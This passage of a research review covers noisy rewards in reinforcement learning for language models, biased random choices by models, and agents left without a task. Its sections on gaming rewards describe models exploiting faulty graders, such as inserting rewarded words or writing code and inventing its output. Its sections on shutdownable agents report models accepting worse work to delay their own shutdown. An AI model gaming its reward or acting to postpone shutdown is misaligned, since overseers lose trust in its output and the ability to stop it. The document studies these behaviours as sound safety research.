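| Perfect | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Correct grader with 40% of rewards flipped | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always 1 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Always 0 | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Reward only for wrong answers | 100% | 100% | −1 |

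J measures only information about correctness, so a format reward can have a J near zero and still rank policies by how often they use the format.

### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what J implies for GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. In the simplest case, with one way to be right and one way to be wrong, p changes on average at the rate

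−η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Since the other factors are positive, the sign of J sets the direction. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the model learns. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and accuracy collapses. At zero the average change disappears, which leaves only random drift like that of the two-arm bandit.

As long as J is positive, its size affects how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. For a problem that the model solves half the time, flipping 40% of rewards cuts the learning speed to a fifth. With a KL penalty, the model settles where the reward and the penalty balance, so a lower J also means lower final accuracy. When J is zero, the model returns to the reference model's accuracy.

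To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and added random errors to the software test results. The model solved about 12.8% of new problems before training. The table shows its average score over five training runs, each with 1,410 updates and no KL penalty.

| J | Wrong programs rewarded | Correct programs rejected | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
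| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the runs were too short to show whether noisy grading eventually leads to the same accuracy as perfect grading. The collapse was also surprisingly large. According to the equation, a J of −0.1 should push the model about a fifteenth as hard as perfect grading at the starting accuracy, yet the score fell further than perfect grading raised it. Rad and colleagues suggest the failing model may have written longer responses. Responses that ran past the length limit got zero, which would have lowered J further.

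In the two rows with a J of 0.3, wrongly rewarding programs did more harm than wrongly rejecting them. The early stage of training explains this better than the late stage. When most programs are wrong, a grader whose only error is rejecting correct programs gives few rewards, so σ is small and each reward has a large effect. Rad and colleagues link the result to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict faster progress when the grader never rejects a correct program.

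### Flipping the rewards for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems using PPO without a KL penalty. They flipped the reward for every response to a randomly chosen share of the questions. With no flips, the model's score on MATH-500 peaked at 75.85%. It still reached 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped (J = 0.2), but training failed with 50% flipped (J = 0).

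Before training, the model scored only about 5% in this experiment but 41.6% in Shao and colleagues' set-up. More than half of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to present answers in the required format, which probably takes less information than learning mathematics.

Llama-3.1-8B tolerated much less noise. Its MATH-500 score dropped to zero when rewards were flipped on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weak reasoning, but the algorithm may also have contributed. If a model gets nearly every answer wrong, flipping the rewards on a question rewards all its responses. GRPO would cancel those identical rewards, but PPO would reinforce the wrong answers because its predicted baseline doesn't account for the flip.

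*Checking the Checkers* cites a study of code generation in which flipping the rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Flipping the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups left the best score within 2 points of clean training. These results contradict Lv and colleagues' argument that flipping rewards for individual responses would do little harm because it would only make correct rewards rarer.

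### Wrong labels

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang dispute the claim that training tolerates so much noise. They rechecked the labels treated as wrong in Shao and colleagues' experiment and found that 16.4% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

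After removing these labels, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining 12,769 problems. The model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained with correct labels; the gap in the original study was about 5 points. It did no better than when trained with a format reward. When given several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

Zhu and Kang also tested how errors made by people affect training. They found mistakes in 62% of 600 examples from a dataset for training models to turn questions into database queries. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals.

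Their claim that the earlier findings of robustness are invalid goes too far. Mislabelled answers can't explain the gains from coin-flip reward, which uses no labels, or why Lv and colleagues' model tolerated flipped rewards. A flipped reward encourages wrong answers in general, while a wrong label rewards the same wrong answer every time. In Shao and colleagues' data, that answer was also the one the model already gave most often.

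J doesn't predict the effect of wrong labels well. If every label is wrong, the grader rejects all correct answers and rewards some wrong ones, so J is negative and accuracy should collapse. But Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved in the original study, and even when trained on the cleaned labels, it beat the untrained model on single attempts. The theory assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be rewarded, which isn't true when the labels are wrong.

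Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, distinguish wrong labels that the model sometimes produces as answers from those it never produces. Training on the first kind reinforces the mistake. With the second kind, every response gets zero reward, so the model learns nothing from that problem under GRPO. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5% on six mathematics tests when 10% of its 800 training problems had labels of the second kind, and 36.1% when 50% did.

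Zhu and Kang found that training with random integers as labels pushed accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, even though most such labels should be harmless because a model rarely produces them. A few chance matches may have been enough to cause the drop, because GRPO gives a rare reward a large advantage.

The effect of wrong labels also depends on the model's prior. Rahman, Shen and colleagues found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) that Llama's results on new mathematics problems got worse once half the labels were wrong, although its training reward rose about as much as with correct labels. Llama had apparently memorised the labels. Wrong labels harmed Qwen less in mathematics, but not in graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining data.

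Rahman and colleagues then changed the prior directly by giving a small Llama model more pretraining on mathematics, followed by examples with written-out reasoning. Afterwards, the model could learn from noisy labels, very few problems and rewards based on its own outputs, none of which had worked before. Examples that contained only final solutions did not have this effect.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

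A model can learn to cause grading errors that depend on what it writes, but not errors that occur at random. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started at about 20% and reached the following scores with different graders.

| Grading error | Score after training |
|---|---|
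| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rewards any answer within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% |
| Rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

Rewarding the word "Certainly" led the model to put it before otherwise normal working, while rewarding "python" led it to write code and make up the result. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, rewarding "python" had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, because that model was good at predicting its code's output.

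The "python" grader gives the maximum reward both to a policy that always answers correctly and to one that always writes "python", so the outcome depends on which policy training reaches first. Once all responses contain the word, they all get the same reward, and GRPO stops changing the model.

J therefore changes during training. If few responses contain the word at first, the grader makes few mistakes and J is close to 1. By the end, the grader rewards nearly every wrong answer and J is close to 0. Measuring the grader's error rate before training wouldn't reveal this drop.

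Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases. The outcome depended mainly on how common a phrase was before training and whether responses containing it were more or less accurate than average. Responses containing "reason step by" and those containing "let me verify" were both slightly less accurate than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses before training, and rewarding it reduced accuracy to 2%, as the model kept repeating its instructions. "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9%, and rewarding it led to 89% accuracy because the model stopped using the phrase.

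Making the grader's error less consistent also helped. When the word "python" earned a reward only half the time, the model learned almost as well as with a correct grader. Correct answers then earned more on average than wrong ones containing the word, so the reward again distinguished the two policies.

Occasional correct grading can also be enough to steer training. A perfect grader at one step in ten largely repaired training with the "Certainly" reward, but preventing the "python" collapse took one at every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded word and learned to combine it with correct working.

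Not every systematic error is easy to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied software tests that naturally let some faulty programs through. Training didn't make the wrongly accepted programs more common, but in two of the three families of runs their share stayed level. In theory, that share should eventually shrink towards zero when J is positive.

### Rewards from a model's own answers

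Some training methods use no answer key. The majority-vote reward described earlier treats the model's most common answer as correct. Other methods reward the model's confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to its own tokens.

These rewards contain no outside information. Changing the answer key would leave the training run unchanged, as it would with coin-flip rewards. But these rewards depend on the model's responses, so if the model's prior favours correct answers, the rewards will too.

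Suppose a model answers 12 in 40% of its attempts at a problem and spreads the rest over other answers. Majority voting will usually reward 12, and training will make it more common whether or not it is correct. The reward is highest when all the answers agree, even on a wrong answer. This concentration comes from the reward itself, unlike the entropy loss from clipping.

Early in training, majority-vote rewards can be more accurate than the majority answers they are based on. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the individual rewards were. If a wrong answer wins with 3 votes out of 16 and the other 13 responses are also wrong, those 13 correctly receive no reward. But the 3 winning responses are rewarded, so the update reinforces a wrong answer.

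The review reports that this method can work well on small sets of problems, including the test questions themselves. The method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 without using the answers. In one study, every reward of this kind eventually led to collapse on large training sets, even in the most stable settings, after roughly 1,000 steps. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

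Rewards for confidence have a similar weakness. When a fixed copy of the model measured confidence, the model in training learned to exploit the reward after about 100 steps. Measuring confidence with the current model kept training stable for 150 steps, but longer runs in other studies collapsed.

An average score can hide a loss of ability. Across three models in another study, 21.6% of problems went from solved to unsolved and only 0.7% became newly solvable, while accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose. The models had become more consistent on problems they could already solve, but they no longer solved some that they used to solve occasionally.

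A small amount of outside information can prevent much of this. In one experiment in the review, correct labels for 20% of the problems stopped the collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when the problems were picked at random.

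## What do trained language models do when options are equal or no task is set?

A trained language model receives no reward as it runs. When its options are equally good, its choice depends on the probabilities it learned in training and on how the software samples from them.

### Temperature

For each possible next token, the model computes a score called a logit. The software converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula

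P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose A and B are equally good answers, but training has left A's logit 1 higher than B's. If we ignore all other tokens, the odds of A against B are exp(1/T) to 1.

| Temperature | A : B |
|---|---|
| 2 | 62 : 38 |
| 1 | 73 : 27 |
| 0.5 | 88 : 12 |
| Close to 0 | 100 : 0 |

Raising the temperature flattens the model's prior, but A remains more likely at every finite temperature. If the logits were equal, every temperature above zero would give a 50:50 split. A high temperature also makes invalid answers more likely, because it raises the probability of unlikely tokens in general.

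Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated probabilities. For some requests, the top two logits differed by more than 14. Even at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows, the leading option would have a probability of 99.9%. A 70:30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

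When GPT-4o was asked to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, at a temperature of 1, it chose A in all 200 attempts. When the two probabilities were swapped, it switched to B. The model used the stated probabilities to decide which option to give, but not how often to give it.

### Coin flips and random numbers

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to make several kinds of random choice, 200 times each. It answered "heads" in 85% of coin flips, 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of attempts.

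*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models at a temperature of 1 with reasoning switched off. Each model simulated a fair coin toss 50 times in each of several languages. The table shows how often each model gave its more common answer.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 96% |
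| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 68% | 74% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 66% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 98% |

The smaller imbalances may be chance, since a fair coin tossed 50 times has about a 7% chance of landing on the same side at least 64% of the time. The larger ones can't be, and they depend on the language as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, but usually heads in French.

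When asked for a whole number between −10 and 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same number every time. Most of the other models varied their answers but favoured 3, 7, −3 and −7.

Counting a model's answers only estimates its probabilities. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed them directly from the logits of 18 families of open models. Ansari then measured their total variation distance from an even distribution, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make all the numbers equally likely.

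When asked for a number from 1 to 10, models tuned to follow instructions chose 7 most often in 28 of 33 tests. People also favour 7, but less strongly. In surveys that Ansari cites, 28.4% of 1,770 people chose it when asked for a number from 0 to 9. For larger ranges, the models had no common favourite, but they almost never chose the first number, the last number or a multiple of 10.

### How tuning reduces variety

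Pretrained models often choose much more evenly than their tuned versions. Ansari compared 15 pairs of base and tuned models, and tuning made the choice less even in every pair. In the most striking case, Gemma 3 4B picked a number from 1 to 30. Its distance from an even choice rose from 0.135 before tuning to 0.966 after, with nearly all the probability on 17.

The base models saw two example requests with answers, while the tuned models saw none, so the prompt may explain part of the gap between them. Jang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights. They took the difference between the weights of a base model and its tuned version, and added a growing fraction of it to the base model. For both models they tested, the choices moved further from the requested probabilities as the fraction grew.

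They also followed OLMo-2 through its released training stages, this time measuring the distance from the requested probabilities, averaged over five tasks that included a fair coin.

| Latest training stage | Distance from requested probabilities |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers | 0.321 |
| Preference training | 0.411 |
| RLVR | 0.442 |

Most of the loss had therefore occurred before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards began. More training doesn't always cause this loss. A version of Qwen2.5 given extensive further pretraining for code scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203, while the instruction-tuned version did worse, at 0.540.

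*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in preference training partly to human annotators, who tend to prefer responses to which the base model already assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Even a reward model that predicted these preferences perfectly would therefore score typical answers higher. The paper also found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model with too much or too little variety, depending on the model and the data, so the OLMo-2 pattern is not a general rule.

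### Positions and labels

If two options are equally good, their order and names should make no difference. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) reports that a model strongly preferred certain letters in its first choice among lettered decks of cards. The model had seen no results yet, so it could not have learned that one deck was better. Shuffling the decks reduced the effect of prompt order but didn't remove it.

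Zheng and colleagues replaced the labels A to D with shapes, Greek letters and random codes. The models still didn't choose evenly, and often favoured one of the new labels even more strongly.

In another test, the models were asked to choose at random from four roses in a row, identical except for a slight blur on the third. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the third rose in 44 of 50 attempts in English and in all 50 in Chinese. The team attributed this to the blur, but a preference for the third position would give the same result.

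Option labels can affect a model's choices more than real differences in reward. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave models three options that were worth 25, 50 and 75 points every time. The table shows how much reward each model lost by not always choosing the best option, as a share of the most it could have lost. In the last column, the best option was labeled "Lowest" and the worst was labeled "Highest".

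| Model | Random strings as labels | Misleading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16% | 79% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 29% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15% | 27% |

Trying each option once would have been enough to find the best one, but the models often chose "Highest", received a positive reward and chose it again. Warning them that the labels might mislead usually reduced the loss, as did adding an instruction to explore, though by widely varying amounts. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

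### Prompts for fairer choices

Jang and colleagues tested ten prompts on GPT-4o, again measuring the distance from the requested probabilities. A plain request for one choice scored 0.52. Naming the model's bias, giving it examples, feeding back its mistakes and asking it to reason step by step all left the score at 0.43 or higher. A prompt to follow a sampling algorithm scored 0.48, because the algorithm needs a random number and the model's random numbers are biased too.

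The model scored 0.03 with two prompts that asked it to describe the distribution instead of choosing, but this task was much easier because the prompt had already stated the probabilities. Opinion surveys were a better test because the model had to estimate how the public would answer. When GPT-4o estimated the whole distribution of answers, its average distance from the real results was 0.22, compared with 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. Shuffling the answer options and rewording the question between calls reduced the error of answering as different people by 21%.

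In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 70B to produce 0 or 1 with probabilities ranging from 0% to 100%. When the prompt mentioned only the probability of a 1, the model's answers were off by 25 percentage points on average. Mentioning both probabilities halved the error. The best wording differed between models, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help.

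An adaptation of rejection sampling, a standard statistical method, worked better. An ordinary program draws a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, and the model keeps or rejects it. To produce 70% ones, for example, the model should keep every 1 and about 43% of the 0s. Across four wordings, this reduced Llama's average error from about 20 points to 6.

Much of the randomness in this method comes from the program. For a fair coin, the model should accept every draw, so a model that follows the method correctly makes no random choice.

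### Equal rewards in the prompt

A prompt can include past choices and their rewards. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 play a game in which they visited Planet X or Planet Y to look for gold. Each planet had gold on 25% of visits. Each model played 200 runs of 100 rounds in each setting.

The models almost always chose X first. At a temperature of 0, each model chose the same planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of its runs. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini switched planets 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time. In an earlier study of such choices, people split them almost evenly on average.

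Averages across runs can hide this persistence. At a temperature of 1, DeepSeek's choices split exactly 50:50 overall in one setting, although most runs strongly favoured one planet. Each run had its own random rewards, so different runs could settle on different planets. Natural policy gradient similarly settled on an arbitrary arm when both arms gave the same reward, but the language model's weights never changed, and only the history in its prompt accumulated.

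Persistence did not lower the models' scores in this game, because both planets were equally likely to yield gold. At a temperature of 0, all three models found gold about 25 times per run, as any strategy would on average. They switched more at higher temperatures, but even at 2, DeepSeek stayed with the same planet after about 85% of failures.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) reports the same pattern when models repeatedly chose which of two other agents to rely on. Even when both agents were equally good, the models tended to choose the same one nearly every time.

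The sign of a constant reward can also affect a model's choices, although it doesn't rank the options. Austin and colleagues forced a model's first choice, varied the reward it received and recorded whether it then tried something else. Qwen3 and OLMo were much more likely to switch after a negative reward than after a positive one. A greedy Q-learner whose values start at zero does the same, but the language models have no table of values. Austin and colleagues suggest that the models learned what size and sign of reward to expect from their training text.

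### Copying from the history

Some models repeat what they see most often. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories of button presses in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time and mostly chose the button with the highest reward so far. In ordinary play with ten buttons, it left about a third of them untried.

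Researchers disagree about how much the rewards in a model's history of attempts matter. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3.5-9B its earlier attempts at programming problems and at tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science game, along with the rewards. The model improved over repeated attempts. Replacing the true rewards with random ones, or removing them, made almost no difference. Reversing them reduced the improvement only slightly.

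To see what the model was doing instead, they measured how often its new programs matched one of the ten in its history.

| History in the prompt | New programs matching an earlier one |
|---|---|
| None | 16.3% |
| Programs without rewards | 34.3% |
| Programs with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Programs with every reward set to 0 | About 27% |

Marking every program as a failure therefore did little to stop the model from copying, and explicitly telling it to try something different did even less. The position of earlier programs had a larger effect. Moving the best one to the end of the history raised the share of new programs that copied it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

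In *Reward Is Enough* (2025), Song, Moeini and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 its previous attempts and their rewards, and alternated between telling it to try something new and telling it to build on its best attempts. On an arithmetic puzzle, its success rate reached 90% after 50 attempts per problem, compared with 49% for choosing the best of many independent attempts. Performance fell when they set every reward to 0. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) likewise found that models gained almost nothing when the rewards were missing or reversed.

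Both teams used ScienceWorld, so the choice of task can't explain the whole disagreement, but they used different models and measured success differently. Song and colleagues tracked the best result so far in their comparison with zero rewards, while Kwon and colleagues tracked the average result of each attempt. Rewards may also matter more when a model can't judge its own attempts, because a model that can already recognise a good program gains little from seeing its reward.

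### Agents without a task

Software can also keep a model running without giving it anything to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. Each model could store notes and send messages to a human operator, who replied only when the model wrote first. After each cycle, the software restarted the model with its full history.

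Each of the 18 runs fell into one of three patterns: the agent gave itself a project, ran experiments on its own behaviour, or wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

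One o3 agent began by reviewing what it already knew about ant colonies and ended with a new route-finding algorithm, a simulation program that it couldn't run, and a list of bugs in that program. A Gemini agent predicted that its next cycle would begin with a message to the operator. It began that cycle by reading its notes instead, then planned to make a less specific prediction. An Opus agent moved from the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced to theories of consciousness.

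No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after the session ended.

The consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus is less surprising given that all the models ran at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which makes repeated runs similar. Each model also had only three runs.

The set-up also encouraged activity and introspection. The prompt said "You have no external task and can do what you want", but it also described the model as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose actively what to explore. It added that the model existed in cycles and that its final response in each cycle was a private note to itself. The agent therefore did have a task of sorts, and its own existence was one of the few subjects in the prompt.

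The operator influenced some runs too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the agent was there to explore whatever interested it. The Opus agent's final theme, that limited time gives life meaning, came after the operator mentioned being mortal. The differences between models are better evidence of their own tendencies, because every model received the same prompt.

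### Models talking to each other

Anthropic has run a similar test in which two copies of one model talk to each other. Its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report published with the model, described a strong and unexpected tendency for long conversations to move towards consciousness and then spiritual themes. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. *Claude Finds God*, an interview with the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish, opens with a sample: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

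According to passages quoted in Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?*, Anthropic hadn't intentionally trained the model to reach a spiritual stage when talking to another model. In one group of conversations, the models discussed consciousness and thanked each other at length, but usually finished before reaching that stage.

Anthropic later repeated the test on several models, with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The opening instruction told the models they could act freely, and its wording varied between conversations. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of the results, lists each model's most common topic.

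| Model | Most common topic | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness | About 72% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness | About 35% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself | About 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether their behaviour was a performance | About 46% |

The most common topic changed between versions from the same company, so it isn't a fixed feature of language models. Even for Claude Opus 4, the model that made the behaviour famous, consciousness was the main topic in only about a third of these conversations. All the topics in the table are about the models or their conversation, perhaps partly because neither copy had a user to help or a subject to discuss.

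## Would an indifferent agent stand still, pick at random or do something else?

An indifferent agent ranks none of its options above another. It might do nothing, pick at random or keep its options open. Each prediction depends on some factor besides indifference, and the training experiments help identify those factors.

### Choosing and picking

*Picking and Choosing* (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, distinguishes choosing from picking. People choose when they take an option because they prefer it, and pick when they take one despite having no preference. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains that people who pick don't decide on the basis of reasons at all. Ullmann-Margalit's example of picking is a shopper facing a row of soup cans.

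Ullmann-Margalit sets three conditions for picking. The person is strictly indifferent between the options, can take only one of them, and would rather take one than none. A shopper who came for soup meets the last condition. Doing nothing is a mistake for the shopper, and for any other agent that has a goal and faces a tie. An agent that is indifferent about everything doesn't meet the condition, because doing nothing is as good to it as any other option.

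Knowing that an agent is indifferent is not enough to predict which option it will take. A shopper who is indifferent between two cans could always take the left one, always take the right one, or toss a coin. To predict the choice, we need to know something else, such as which can is closer to the shopper's hand.

A greedy Q-learner whose values are all zero still acts at every step, and it takes the first action on its list if its code uses NumPy's argmax. It is a counterexample to some economists' claim that no one can choose between options without preferring one. *Must Austrians Embrace Indifference* quotes Murray Rothbard, who held that a truly indifferent person "cannot and will not choose" between two alternatives, so every action shows a preference. Saying that the Q-learner prefers the first action would use the same word for a ranking and a tie-breaking rule.

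Stone's *The Concept of Picking* also distinguishes picking from following a hunch and from holding a lottery, such as a coin toss. An indifferent agent may therefore pick without choosing at random. A coin toss gives even odds because of the coin, but a shopper who reaches for one of two identical cans may take the left one nearly every time.

### Training agents to choose at random

The most direct experiments concern episode length. An agent that does better in longer episodes has a reason to resist shutdown, so Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tried to train agents to perform well in both shorter and longer episodes without preferring either, in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*.

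The agents moved around small grids and collected coins. In the main example, the episode ended after four steps unless the agent entered a square with a button, which added four more. The agent's best possible result was a coin worth 2 in the short episode and a coin worth 3 in the long one.

Thornley and colleagues made two changes to the ordinary reward for coins. They divided it by the most that the agent could have collected in an episode of that length, so a perfect short episode and a perfect long one both earned 1. They also grouped episodes into series and multiplied each reward by

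λ^(N − (i − 1)/k)

where i is the episode's position in the series, N is the number of earlier episodes in the series that had the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is 0.9. They call this the Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST.

In a series of two episodes with two possible lengths, an agent that always collects the best coin earns 1 in the first episode. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5 (about 0.95) if the length is the same and 0.9^−0.5 (about 1.05) if it is different. An agent that always takes the long episode earns 1.95 in total, while one that picks a length at random, with equal probability, earns 2.00 on average. Alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent doesn't observe its earlier choices, so it can't alternate on purpose.

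The advantage of mixing grows with the number of episodes in a series. The experiments used series of 64 episodes, in which a perfect agent would earn a total reward of about 19 by always choosing the same length and about 67 by choosing evenly between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible in each.

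They measured how random the agent's choice of length was by its entropy, which they call neutrality. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 for a 50:50 split and 0 for an agent that always chooses the same length. Ten agents trained with the shrinking reward averaged 0.99. Ten trained on the plain value of the coins averaged 0.20, about what a 97:3 split would give, and nearly always pressed the button. The first group collected 90% of the value available in the episodes they chose, and the second group collected 94%.

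Each of these agents learned a single grid and stored its policy in a table. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. In the October 2026 revision, they report that networks trained with the shrinking reward scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality with two algorithms, while networks trained on the plain value of the coins scored 0.00. The networks with the shrinking reward also collected a larger share of the available coins on the new grids. Cullen, Garland and colleagues suggest that random choice reduced overfitting, the tendency to learn details that apply only to the training grids.

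### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

Cullen and colleagues also trained language models with the shrinking reward. The prompts described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and asked the model when it would shut down and how good its work would be. In April 2026 they reported a neutrality of 0.96 for one model. They later found that the order of the options had partly caused their results, a bias that language models also show in other choices. For the revision they trained four larger models, shuffled the options and let the models reason before answering.

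The revision also includes a test that the models hadn't trained for. In one prompt, a model writing a legal summary has a 65% chance of an early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35% chance of a late one, when it would score 9. It can spend time on a script that changes the chances to 25% and 75%. Doing so lowers the scores to 1 and 7 but raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

A model that maximised its expected score would write the script, but one with no preference about when it shuts down shouldn't, because the script makes its work worse at either shutdown time. Thornley and colleagues compare writing the script to deciding something by a coin toss and then paying to bias the coin.

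The table compares models trained on the task score alone with models trained on the shrinking reward. The columns on paying show how often a model accepted lower scores to make a late shutdown more likely. In the small-gain version, doing so raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

| Model | Neutrality, task score | Neutrality, shrinking reward | Paid, task score | Paid, shrinking reward | Paid for small gain, task score | Paid for small gain, shrinking reward |
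|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

The neutrality scores come from only eight answers per prompt, so even a perfect 50:50 policy would average about 0.90. This means gpt-oss-20b was close to picking evenly.

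A general increase in randomness doesn't explain well why payments fell as the reward shrank. Randomness alone would push the payment rates towards 50%, but two of the models went slightly below 50% in the small-gain version, and the models still declined at least 92% of the time when paying also lowered the expected score.

The change was only partial, since all four models still paid in most of their answers on the main test and Gemma hardly changed. Training a model to choose evenly between shutdown times made it more indifferent to them, but it still tended strongly to raise the expected score.

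### Does random choice show indifference?

Thornley and colleagues define an agent as preferring X to Y if it would always choose X, and as lacking a preference if it would choose randomly between them. They argue that this matches how we judge people, since we wouldn't normally say that someone who chooses X 60% of the time prefers it.

The definition gives odd results for some software. It implies that the Q-learner with all-zero values prefers the first action on its list, and that a language model has no preference whenever a high temperature makes it occasionally choose a low-probability option.

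Slightly improving one option is a better test of indifference. Suppose an agent picks randomly between A and B, and someone adds to A a little of something the agent wants. If the agent ranked A and B as equal before, it should now always take A. If it still picks randomly, it has what decision theorists call a preferential gap, meaning that it ranks neither option above the other but doesn't rank them as equal either. The test also works on an agent with a fixed tie-breaking rule, because a small improvement to the option it never takes should make it switch.

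Thornley and colleagues argue that their agents have preferential gaps. The agents consistently chose a long episode with a coin worth 2 over a long episode with a coin worth 1, but picked randomly between either of these and a short episode with a coin worth 1. If they had valued the short episode exactly as much as each long one, they would also have valued the two long ones equally, and they did not. This evidence combines results from agents trained separately on different grids, so no single agent has shown the whole pattern.

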